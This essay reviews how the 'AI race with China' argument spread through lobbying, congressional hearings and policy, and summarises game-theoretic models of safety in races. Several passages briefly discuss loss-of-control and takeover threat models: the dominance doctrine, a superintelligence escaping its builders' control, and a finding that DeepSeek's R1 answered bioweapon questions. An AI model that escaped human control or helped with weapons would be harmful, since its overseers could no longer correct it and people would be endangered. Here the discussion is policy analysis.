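Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to China back to 2017. The article draws on a paper its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. In 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, set a goal for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The same year, Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Altman said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

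Other companies soon used the argument for their own purposes. In 2018, after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell software to the armed forces, cited China when they called for a bigger military AI budget. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts. But the Pentagon had other reasons to want AI in those years, so the contracts do not show that the argument worked.

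Under President Biden, the argument supported restrictions on China. The administration limited chip exports in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Afterwards, more officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would permanently dominate the others. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei promoted a similar strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would develop AI quickly while keeping the best chips from its rivals.

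The Trump administration kept the language of a race but changed much of the policy. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that winning meant getting the world to run on American technology, which is a reason to sell more chips abroad. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed for "global dominance" through wide adoption of American products, and it discouraged states from regulating AI. People who agree that America must win can still disagree about whether selling chips or withholding them would help.

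Transformer's history consists of well-chosen quotations, which establish that influential people made the argument and what they wanted at the time. It does not count how often they made other arguments, so it cannot show how important this one was. Transformer also discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, supported some of the think tanks that helped shape Biden's policy. This connection probably makes the article more credible, because the article criticises ideas that its own funder helped to spread.

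### Race language in Congress

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied a smaller set of texts more systematically, using about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach grouped passages of one to six lines by theme and noted the beliefs about AI that witnesses and senators seemed to share. Three beliefs came up repeatedly: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building it on behalf of American values and interests. Leach calls the third belief "AI nationalism".

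The examples of AI nationalism differ. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, asked the senators to weigh security against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons worried that China wanted its AI to reinforce the values of the Communist Party, and asked how the United States could promote AI that strengthens open societies. Rijul Gupta, who runs the AI company DeepMedia, warned against copying China's regulations. Gupta's point does not depend on a race, since someone can dislike Chinese regulation without thinking the two countries are competing to build anything.

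The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, doubted that a pause in AI development would ever happen, and compared the industry to a gold rush with few law enforcers. The comparison fits pressure between companies better than pressure from China, because prospectors compete with their neighbours, but both kinds of pressure can lead a senator to think that slowing down is unrealistic.

Leach gives representative quotations but no counts, and puts the number of witnesses at 21 in one place and 16 in another. This makes it hard to rely on the finding that ten of sixteen came from industry. Senators and executives used similar language at the hearings, but the senators may already have held these beliefs, so the similarity does not show that they took the language from the executives.

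Gilad Abiri, a law professor, is less interested in where the argument came from than in whether its advice is sound. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes a policy called the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a government weakens safety rules to gain speed and expects to restore them once it is safely ahead. The policy makes sense only if three assumptions hold:

- A lead gained through speed lasts.
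- Regulation slows developers down enough to affect who leads.
- Being first improves national security by more than hasty deployment harms it.

Abiri rejects all three. Abiri's case against a lasting lead is persuasive, but some of the evidence is weak. For example, the article cites a fall in the American lead on Arena from 9.3% to 1.7% in about a year, a comparison with the same flaw as the 2.7% figure in Stanford's 2026 edition. Epoch AI's estimates in months support the same conclusion better.

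The evidence on the second assumption comes largely from environmental regulation, and one review found that its effects on competitiveness were generally small. AI may be different because it advances so fast. If the best score rises by 14 points a year, a three-month delay puts a developer about 3.5 points behind the trend, more than four times the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2026. Such a delay could easily change which company leads, but would be less likely to change which country does.

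### The submissions of March 2025

In February 2025, the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. According to Just Security, AI companies, think tanks, civil society groups and news publishers replied. President Trump had already ordered officials to sustain and enhance America's "global AI dominance", so respondents knew what kind of argument the administration would like. OpenAI opened its submission with a quotation from that order, and Google quoted Vice President Vance. The companies' language is good evidence of how they thought they could persuade the administration, but weaker evidence of what they believed.

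Meyer (2025) observed at the time, in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, that the companies did not all want the same things, and the primary sources support this.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Federal override for companies that join a voluntary programme | No request | Federal override for frontier models |
| Copyrighted training data | Protect fair use | No request | Protect fair use and data-mining exceptions |
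| Chip exports | Looser for friendly countries, strict for China | Tighter | "Balanced" rules that burden American cloud companies less |
| Energy | Faster permits, new power lines, public finance | 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, faster permits | Faster permits, new power lines |
| Government testing of models | Voluntary | Build the capacity now; compulsory if evidence shows critical risks | Standards developed with industry and allied countries |

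#### OpenAI

OpenAI (2025) cited China in support of all five of its main proposals. It counted American states' AI laws among China's strategic advantages because American companies would have to obey them and Chinese companies might avoid them. It wanted Congress to shield companies from such laws if they volunteered to work with the federal government on testing.

OpenAI made the China argument most dramatically on copyright. American courts allow some copying without permission under a doctrine called fair use, and OpenAI wanted the government to defend the use of that doctrine for AI training. If Chinese developers could use any data they liked while American companies lost fair use, OpenAI wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". This assumes that access to copyrighted text matters more than chips, researchers or money, and OpenAI did not estimate how much worse its models would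 be without that text. OpenAI might also have solved the problem by paying licence fees.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. OpenAI proposed keeping the tiers but moving more countries into the top one and removing their limits. China would stay in the bottom tier, possibly with controls on more kinds of chips. OpenAI also suggested that officials treat the world outside China and its few allies as a "Total Addressable Market", a sales term for everyone who might buy a product.

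Some of OpenAI's descriptions of China went further than the evidence. It called DeepSeek both "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled". At the time, DeepSeek was still funded by Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, and the national AI fund did not invest until more than a year later. The claim about control is harder to check. OpenAI also wrote that the Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, whereas Transformer describes the 2017 plan's goal as becoming a world leader by that date.

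#### Anthropic

Anthropic (2025) told the government that "powerful AI" could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027, and used China mainly to argue for tighter export controls. It recommended:

- restricting the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for sale to China within the existing rules;
- requiring countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with the United States before hosting more than 50,000 American chips;
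- lowering the number of chips that buyers in the middle tier could order without review, which was then just under 1,700 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $40 million;
- giving the agency that enforces export controls more money.

Anthropic used the language of a race with China to argue for government testing of AI models, citing DeepSeek's R1. It had found that R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the wording was clearly malicious. Anthropic did not consider R1 itself a direct threat to national security, but wanted the government to be able to check later models, including American ones. It thought developers should have to run such tests if evidence showed that AI posed critical national security risks, although this would take Anthropic time and money.

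Abiri misses this difference. The article quotes Anthropic's request to "identify and eliminate regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment" as evidence that companies were pleading for regulatory relief. In the original, the sentence continues "at the federal agencies" and is in a section on helping civil servants use AI. Anthropic had a commercial interest in asking the government to buy AI products faster, but it was not asking for weaker safety rules for developers.

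After the administration published its plan, Anthropic said strict export controls and transparency standards for AI development were crucial to "securing American AI leadership". Four months earlier, OpenAI had cited much the same goal to argue against state regulation.

#### Google

Google said less about China. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025), Google wrote that "we are in a global AI competition" and that America's lead was "not assured", but it usually did not name the opponent. It did mention China in a passage on patents, where it reported that the number of American patents granted to Chinese holders had risen by more than 30% in a year. It argued that foreign owners could use wrongly granted patents to block American AI companies. Google therefore wanted to preserve a procedure for challenging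 such patents, which would also help it against American patent holders. The short summary Google published of its submission does not mention China.

Google, itself a cloud provider, objected to the Diffusion Rule because it placed "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud providers. It also complained that policymakers had paid too much attention to AI's risks. Like OpenAI, it asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models and to protect access to training data.

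#### What the requests have in common

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all wanted more electricity. OpenAI (2025) raised the subject again in October, calling electricity a "strategic asset" that underpins America's advantage in AI. Their requests on chips match their business interests fairly closely. Google rents out data centres around the world, so limits on foreign data centres mean it loses customers. Anthropic does not sell chips, and tighter controls hinder its Chinese competitors.

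But commercial interest does not fully explain what developers ask for. Anthropic also trains on copyrighted text and would benefit from a broad reading of fair use, yet it did not ask for one. Its request for testing is also hard to explain as a way to raise short-term profit, although a company that already tests its models might gain if slower competitors had to do the same.

### Nvidia and Meta

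Nvidia, which sells chips, has used the race to argue for fewer restrictions on selling them. Transformer quotes the company describing export controls as "misguided" and saying that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Sacks similarly argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, a much stronger chip than the H20 that Anthropic had wanted to restrict.

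Anthropic and Nvidia could both sincerely want America to win and still disagree about whether export controls help. The controls deprive Chinese developers of good chips now, but they also create customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. Anthropic emphasises the first effect and Nvidia the second. Settling the disagreement would require comparing how much training the controls prevent with how much sooner Chinese chips improve because of them.

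Meta has often made its case through groups that it funds. In 2025 one of them, the American Edge Project, ran Facebook and television advertisements about an AI race with China. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, argued that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel with two Chinese scientists, where he called for international cooperation on AI. Kelly responded that Chinese propaganda was trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres, and that politicians like Sanders were falling for it. Meta is spending so much on data centres that opposition to them could hurt it badly. But Kelly does not speak for Meta, which may not agree with everything the group says.

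Political donations bring talk of a race with China to a larger audience. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a campaign fund called Leading the Future in August 2025. It raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that it says would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta has two campaign funds of its own, one devoted to California.

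### What Chinese officials and developers say

The Chinese government's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading the technology through many industries, most urgently to strengthen the economy and deal with demographic problems. Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in the plan. China's state planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A government can badly want to lead in such a technology without believing that the first country to pass some threshold wins for good.

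The official language shifted a little in 2026. The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March, commits to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which Transformer considers too cautious to be a commitment to any particular approach. Spending changed more. Three months later the state began to invest in DeepSeek, which wants to build AGI. But the reported terms include no research goals, and Transformer notes that Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute for a national project.

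The term AGI can mislead because its usual Chinese equivalent translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a rival to the human mind. A reader in Washington might take the research on general-purpose models in Z.ai's prospectus as a plan to reach AGI, while an investor in Hong Kong might see it as work on an ordinary product.

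Chinese leaders use the language of rivalry. Abiri quotes President Xi Jinping urging officials in 2018 to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leaders, that China must master advanced chips and basic software. The computer scientist Gao Wen called AI a "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers" in *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper.

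Most of these quotations support a weaker claim than Abiri's conclusion that party leaders see AI as a zero-sum contest for national survival. The official headline of Xi's 2025 speech, which Abiri cites, calls for self-reliance and a strong focus on applications. A country that cannot freely buy foreign chips has good reason to want its own, whether or not it is racing anyone to AGI. Xi also warned in the speech of "unprecedented risks". Gao's sentence comes closer to describing an arms race, but it is from a scientist's article, not a policy statement.

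China has also relaxed regulation to help its AI industry. A draft of its 2023 rules on generative AI would have required companies to get a licence before offering any service and to guarantee that their models' output was true. The final version dropped both requirements but kept security assessments, algorithm registration and political limits on content. American companies cite the race when they ask for similar changes. But governments often soften rules to help a new industry grow, and Abiri acknowledges that outsiders have to guess at Beijing's reasons because it does not publish its internal debates.

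Chinese officials present their country abroad as the cooperative one. At the British AI safety summit in 2023, Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui said that all countries had equal rights to develop and use AI. In *AI's Great Power Paradox*, Hine compares the two governments' action plans and finds that both promise to benefit "the people", which in China's case supposedly means everyone in the world. Hine points out that this excludes domestic critics and the Uighurs, whom the government monitors with AI. The Chinese statements deserve the same suspicion as American lobbying, because a country short of chips would benefit if everyone agreed that nobody should withhold them.

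Chinese developers' goals are more ambitious than the state's plans. Transformer reports that the heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive called AGI the company's primary objective. These goals resemble OpenAI's. Fewer of the Chinese developers seem to say that their company must succeed so that China can defeat another country. When Liang complained about the ban on advanced chips in a 2024 interview, he was describing an obstacle to DeepSeek's work. MiniMax's Yan Junjie also wanted faster development, but he was answering a question about profits.

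Opinion in China is also more divided on how to reach AGI. Several prominent scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, think that AGI will need a body to act in the physical world. American developers have mostly bet on training larger models with more compute. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that this bet would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer chips and less money.

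If Ng is right, China's focus on applications could be partly a result of scarcity and might change once the scarcity ends. DeepSeek's new funding will be an early test. The public evidence so far points mainly to a national effort to apply AI widely, along with several companies that want to build AGI for their own reasons, though it does not rule out a secret government programme.

### Is the race mutual?

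People who call the race a fiction usually mean a particular kind of race. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. He uses the phrase "dangerous fiction" for the idea that both countries are racing towards a decisive strategic advantage. The Wire China has published the argument that American companies are running this race against each other and using the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it. In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026) go further and call the term "AI race" a misnomer.

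Others think the rivalry is real, regardless of who profits from talking about it. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes both companies and governments as making dangerous bets that could affect Taiwan. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins, but still describes the two countries as being in a struggle to dominate AI.

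The belief that the race has a finish line rests on what Amadori and colleagues call the "dominance doctrine". In this doctrine, AI eventually does most of the work of improving AI, so whoever is ahead at that point improves fastest and widens its lead. The leader then uses its superior AI to develop weapons and defences that no rival can match. If this is right, a lead of a few months when AI reaches that stage could decide the outcome. The doctrine also assumes that people will be able to control such a system. Those who expect to lose control agree with much of the reasoning about speed but draw the opposite conclusion, because they think the winner would lose control too.

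Anthropic once applied similar reasoning to companies. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch to investors in which it predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". In the August 2026 scores, OpenAI was almost level with Anthropic and Moonshot was only months behind, so there was little sign of such a lead. AI may not yet be doing enough of the research for this to be a fair test of the prediction, but investors who bought shares expecting a permanent lead now have less reason to be confident of one.

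Much of the dispute is about whether Beijing's intentions matter. A supporter of the dominance doctrine could accept everything Ó hÉigeartaigh says about China's plans and still worry that DeepSeek or Alibaba might build decisive AI without a national plan, and that the Chinese government could then take control of it. The government's power over these companies makes that concern reasonable, but a worry about what China might do later cannot justify telling Congress that China is already racing to AGI. Evidence about present intentions also matters for diplomacy, because an agreement to go slowly is easier to reach with a government that is not in a hurry.

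Talk of a race could also help to start one. Washington might restrict chips because it expects a race, for example, and Beijing might respond by paying for Chinese ones. Each government could then cite the other's behaviour as proof that it was right. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) treats the narrative and an actual race as separate dangers, and warns that either could encourage people to cut corners on safety. Roy Austin of Howard University similarly fears a race to the bottom that erodes civil rights, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. Austin contributed to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays against the arms race framing.

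Transformer reports that Samm Sacks, an American researcher, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant told the meeting that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. This is only one person's account, but it is a plausible example of how American talk of a race could affect safety in a country where American companies have no lobbyists.

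### Interests, motives and effects

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the idea of an arms race with China a "critical asset" for American AI companies because it wins them government support. That is probably true, and it is a good reason not to take the companies' word for it, though it doesn't show that they are wrong. Their interest matters most when nobody else can check their claims. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making DeepSeek's R1 look dangerous, but anyone can download R1 and ask it the questions Anthropic asked. OpenAI had a similar interest in saying that the Communist Party controlled DeepSeek, and readers mostly had to take that claim on trust.

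Critics of the race narrative can have interests too. Nvidia would sell more chips if American officials stopped worrying about China, and Chinese officials would like the export controls to end. Their disagreement with OpenAI is not enough reason to believe them.

People can also profit from an idea they sincerely believe. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the survival of the free world was at stake, and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy. He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. He could be promoting his own investments or acting on a sincere prediction, and his essay is consistent with both. Internal documents would be better evidence of motive, as would cases in which a company kept making the argument after doing so began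 to hurt its interests.

A developer can describe AI competition as a race and still favor slowing down. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that pausing American AI development would hand power to adversaries, but in 2026 he called for a slowdown. He may have changed his mind about the risks, or he may think a slowdown under the right conditions is different from a pause.

The argument's effects are just as hard to judge from texts. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, but opponents had given him many other reasons to do so. In 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation said the United States would lose to China without it. The House of Representatives passed the ban, but Congress did not enact it, even though both parties agreed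 that America had to win.

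## What formal models of a race predict

Lobbying documents are poor evidence of how a company would behave in a real race. Economists and political scientists study that question with formal models. They specify who is competing, what each competitor wants and what it would lose by being cautious, then work out what self-interested competitors would do. These models can help identify which facts would make a race more dangerous, but they cannot forecast what Anthropic or DeepSeek will do next year.

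### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model that later researchers still use as a point of comparison. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, under these assumptions:

- Each team has a capability, c, and some teams are more capable than others.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
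- Precautions cost speed. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

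Suppose there are two teams and each knows how capable the other is. The leader is ahead by Δ, the difference between their capabilities, and chooses a safety level s. The follower has two options:

- Let the leader win. The leader's AI is safe with probability s, and the follower values that outcome at 1 − e, so this option is worth s(1 − e) on average.
- Cut corners and win. The follower has to make up the leader's advantage, so its own safety level must be just below s − Δ. This option is worth almost s − Δ.

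Cutting corners pays if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. If it goes above Δ/e, the follower will overtake it, so it stops there, or at 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1:

leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and Δ/e

Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula. It describes a Nash equilibrium, in which neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

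| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 87.5% |

If the leader has a lead of 0.2 and a safety level of 0.4, and enmity is 0.5, the follower could win with a safety level of 0.2, which is worth 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, which is also 0.2. The follower therefore has no reason to lower its safety level to win, but it would if the leader were any safer.

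The lead is measured in the same units as safety, so a lead of 0.2 means that the follower would have to give up a fifth of all possible precautions to catch up. Converting a lead in months to these units requires knowing how much time precautions take. Kimi K3 was about four and a half months behind the best American model in August 2026. If dropping every precaution saved a developer a year, the American lead would be 0.375, and at an enmity of 0.5 the leader could maintain a safety level of 0.75. If dropping them saved only three months, the follower could not catch up that way and the leader could be completely safe. The gap between two countries' models is therefore not enough to determine how dangerous their competition is.

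### Money and hostility

If more money increases capability, funding the follower makes the leader less safe. A funding round that cut the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 would halve the leader's safety. Funding the leader lengthens the lead, which can improve safety even if the money doesn't pay for more safety researchers. This works only if the leader uses its advantage to be more cautious.

Talk of a race can affect safety by changing enmity, but the derivation includes only the follower's enmity. American speeches about beating China would change the safety level of an American developer in the lead if they persuaded Chinese developers or officials that an American victory would be very bad for China, but not if only Americans believed them. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites a statement that could have this effect. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei called for democracies to use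 AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which would give China and Russia a clear reason to worry.

The follower may also be American. OpenAI was less than a month behind Anthropic in August. In the original model, every team feels the same enmity towards every other, so only the gap between first and second place matters. If enmity varies, each rival sets its own limit of Δ/e on the leader's safety level, and the leader has to stay within the lowest. A friendly rival 0.05 behind with an enmity of 0.1 would allow a safety level of 0.5, while a hostile one 0.4 behind with an enmity of 1 would allow only 0.4. A distant Chinese developer could therefore put more pressure on Anthropic than OpenAI does, but only if it is much more hostile.

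Money might also make a race safer by changing what decides it. If a race depends mainly on who has the most chips, skipping a few weeks of tests will rarely change the winner. Armstrong and colleagues let capability range from 0 to a maximum, μ, where a high μ means that capability matters much more than corner-cutting. For two teams that know each other's capability and have an enmity of 1, raising μ from 1 to 2 reduces the average risk of disaster from 67% to 42%.

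### What competitors know about each other

In this model, teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. The risks below are for two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| What each team knows | Risk at enmity 0.5 | Risk at enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 67% |
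| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about any team's capability, including its own, cannot tell whether cutting corners on safety would change who wins. Doing so probably would not change the result, and it would make the team's own victory more dangerous. A leader that knows a rival is close behind also knows that a little more caution would lose it the race. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take risks, and sometimes that includes every team in the race.

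Each team in this model makes one choice and never sees what the others do, so no team can slow down in response to another. The model therefore doesn't show that developers should keep their test results secret. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that keep advancing until each decides to stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops can count on its rival to notice and do the same. If the firms find out after a long enough delay, both may keep going until disaster strikes.

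The outcome also depends on trust if each firm thinks the other may be a type that never stops. Low trust always ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms might stop immediately or never stop. Faster detection can then make things worse for a while, because each firm is tempted to let the other stop first.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published two months later, presents a second model, in which secrecy about unreleased AI systems causes a similar problem. A firm can build up a lead before its rival can react, and a longer delay makes it more tempting to break an informal truce. Such delays already exist, since Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before its launch. Publishing capabilities may therefore intensify the race if no firm intends to slow down, but it makes it easier for firms to slow down together.

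### How dangerous does AI have to be?

Competitors can restrain themselves without a government if they think the risk of disaster is high enough. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety research advances at a steady pace, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the best AI system is ahead of it. Both firms race when that risk is low and keep pace with safety research when it is high. In between, they could do either, depending on what each expects of the other. Faster safety research and more patient firms make restraint more likely. A developer with large bills due next year has reason to be impatient, although the paper's model does not include debts.

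Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, used a different kind of model, in which developers copy whichever strategy earns the most, to calculate how high the risk must be. Careful developers move at speed 1, while careless ones move at a higher speed, v, but have a probability p of a setback in which they lose everything. If the prize is large and close, two thresholds for p matter.

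If everyone is careless, they reach the prize v times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − p. They would all do better by being careful if v(1 − p) is less than 1, which means that p is greater than 1 − 1/v. But caution spreads only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3v). The 3 appears because, leaving aside speed and risk, a careless developer wins one and a half prizes in total against one careful rival and one careless rival, by beating the first and splitting the prize with the second. A careful developer wins only half a prize in total, by splitting it with the careful rival and losing to the careless one.

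If carelessness makes developers 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, developers as a group gain from taking the risk. Above 78%, they become careful without being told to. Between the two, carelessness spreads even though developers would all be better off if everyone were careful, and Han and colleagues think regulation would help in this range. They measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, so a public that gets none of the profits might want regulation at a much lower risk.

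When the prize is far away, the income developers earn along the way matters more and careful strategies do better. Investors who value a developer for its sales may therefore encourage more caution than investors betting on it to reach AGI first.

### Safer technology and desperate followers

Safety research can increase the total risk if it encourages competitors to use a technology they would otherwise have avoided. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn to control a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A state that waits long enough learns to use the technology safely.

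In one example, enmity between the two states is 0.3. If deploying the most powerful version carries a 25% risk of disaster, both states can settle on avoiding it. If research reduces that risk to 15%, both deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage, and the total risk rises. Further improvements do reduce the total risk, because the states are already deploying that version. Research also reduces the total risk when enmity is high, since very hostile states are more willing to take the risk from the start.

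Stafford and colleagues' results suggest that sharing a complete solution for controlling AI would be safe, but that sharing a partial one could backfire between countries that are not very hostile. This complicates the popular proposal that countries share such solutions. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make this proposal in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, comparing it to the United States telling the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

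They also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about how the size of a lead affects safety. In the older model the highest score always wins, so a follower can never win by taking a chance on a technology it barely understands. When luck plays a part, a hostile follower with a reasonable chance of success may gamble because it is behind, and may become more careful if it catches up. A follower that is hopelessly behind gives up. When enmity is moderate, the older conclusion that a close race is more dangerous still holds. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) looks for the effect of falling behind in people's behaviour as well as in equations.

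### Companies with more money

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closest to modelling access to capital. In its model, each firm divides a limited stock of resources between speed and safety. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few competitors, it can also make the resulting AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on precautions, but above a critical number of competitors it makes the AGI more dangerous.

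Above that number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it might as well try to win. This could explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it, though they might also believe that their own company is safer than the others.

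In the model, when a fixed amount of resources is spread over more firms, they put more of it into speed. It therefore matters to investors and governments whether new money strengthens an existing developer or creates another competitor. But the critical number of firms depends on the model's assumptions, and nobody knows whether the seven Chinese and five American developers exceed it.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also concludes that each company races harder when there are more competitors. Gan models three companies during a period in which AI increasingly takes over AI research. When they compete, the period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common limit on the share of compute they spend on making models more capable, the period lasts 69 months and the probability is about 4%.

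Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of competition that would make companies move at that speed, so neither figure is a prediction. The more interesting result is how much a common limit would slow them. More safety spending would help much less. If every company raised the share of compute it spends on safety from 5% to 25% without agreeing to slow down, the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%. Delay lowers the risk so much in this model because safety knowledge builds up over time and protects every later system.

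Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, so in the model it would not slow the race.

The two models differ on what one company can achieve alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm convincingly commits to going slowly, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's main calculation, the rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets much less safety than it would under a common rule. Gan adds that rivals' reactions depend on how the prize works, so neither result is good evidence about how OpenAI would respond if Anthropic paused.

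### Does a lead buy safety?

Supporters of export controls often argue that a country needs a comfortable lead to be careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). On this view, the United States could use part of its lead for extra safety work at the most dangerous moment, then negotiate international rules from a position of strength.

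Armstrong and colleagues' formula supports the basic idea. If export controls lengthened the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 at an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety would rise from 0.4 to 0.6. But the model assumes that the prize is the same whether the leader wins narrowly or easily, so the leader has no use for its spare speed except to take more precautions. A real company that is six months ahead can also use the time to sign up customers, raise money at a higher valuation or extend its lead.

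*Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives the leader more choice. In the cautious outcome, the leader gets a certain distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. This resembles what Aschenbrenner had in mind, but the leader does this only if the danger to its own profits is great enough. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the current American government would use a lead this way, because in their view it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want.

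Export controls may hold back Chinese developers such as Moonshot, but they do not slow American ones such as OpenAI, so Anthropic could still feel unable to wait. If the controls leave a hostile Chinese developer behind but still capable, they could also produce the desperate follower that Stafford and colleagues warn about. They do not conclude that anyone should help the follower catch up, and they think reducing enmity may be more effective. In their model, reducing enmity never makes things worse.

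### Does racing defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. Someone who wants the United States to race presumably believes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the survival of the country that built it, if that country lost control of it. Even if the system stayed under control, whoever commanded it might become too powerful for American democracy to restrain.

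Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two governments face a trust dilemma, not the better-known prisoner's dilemma.

| | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | Race |
| Trust dilemma | Hold back | Race |

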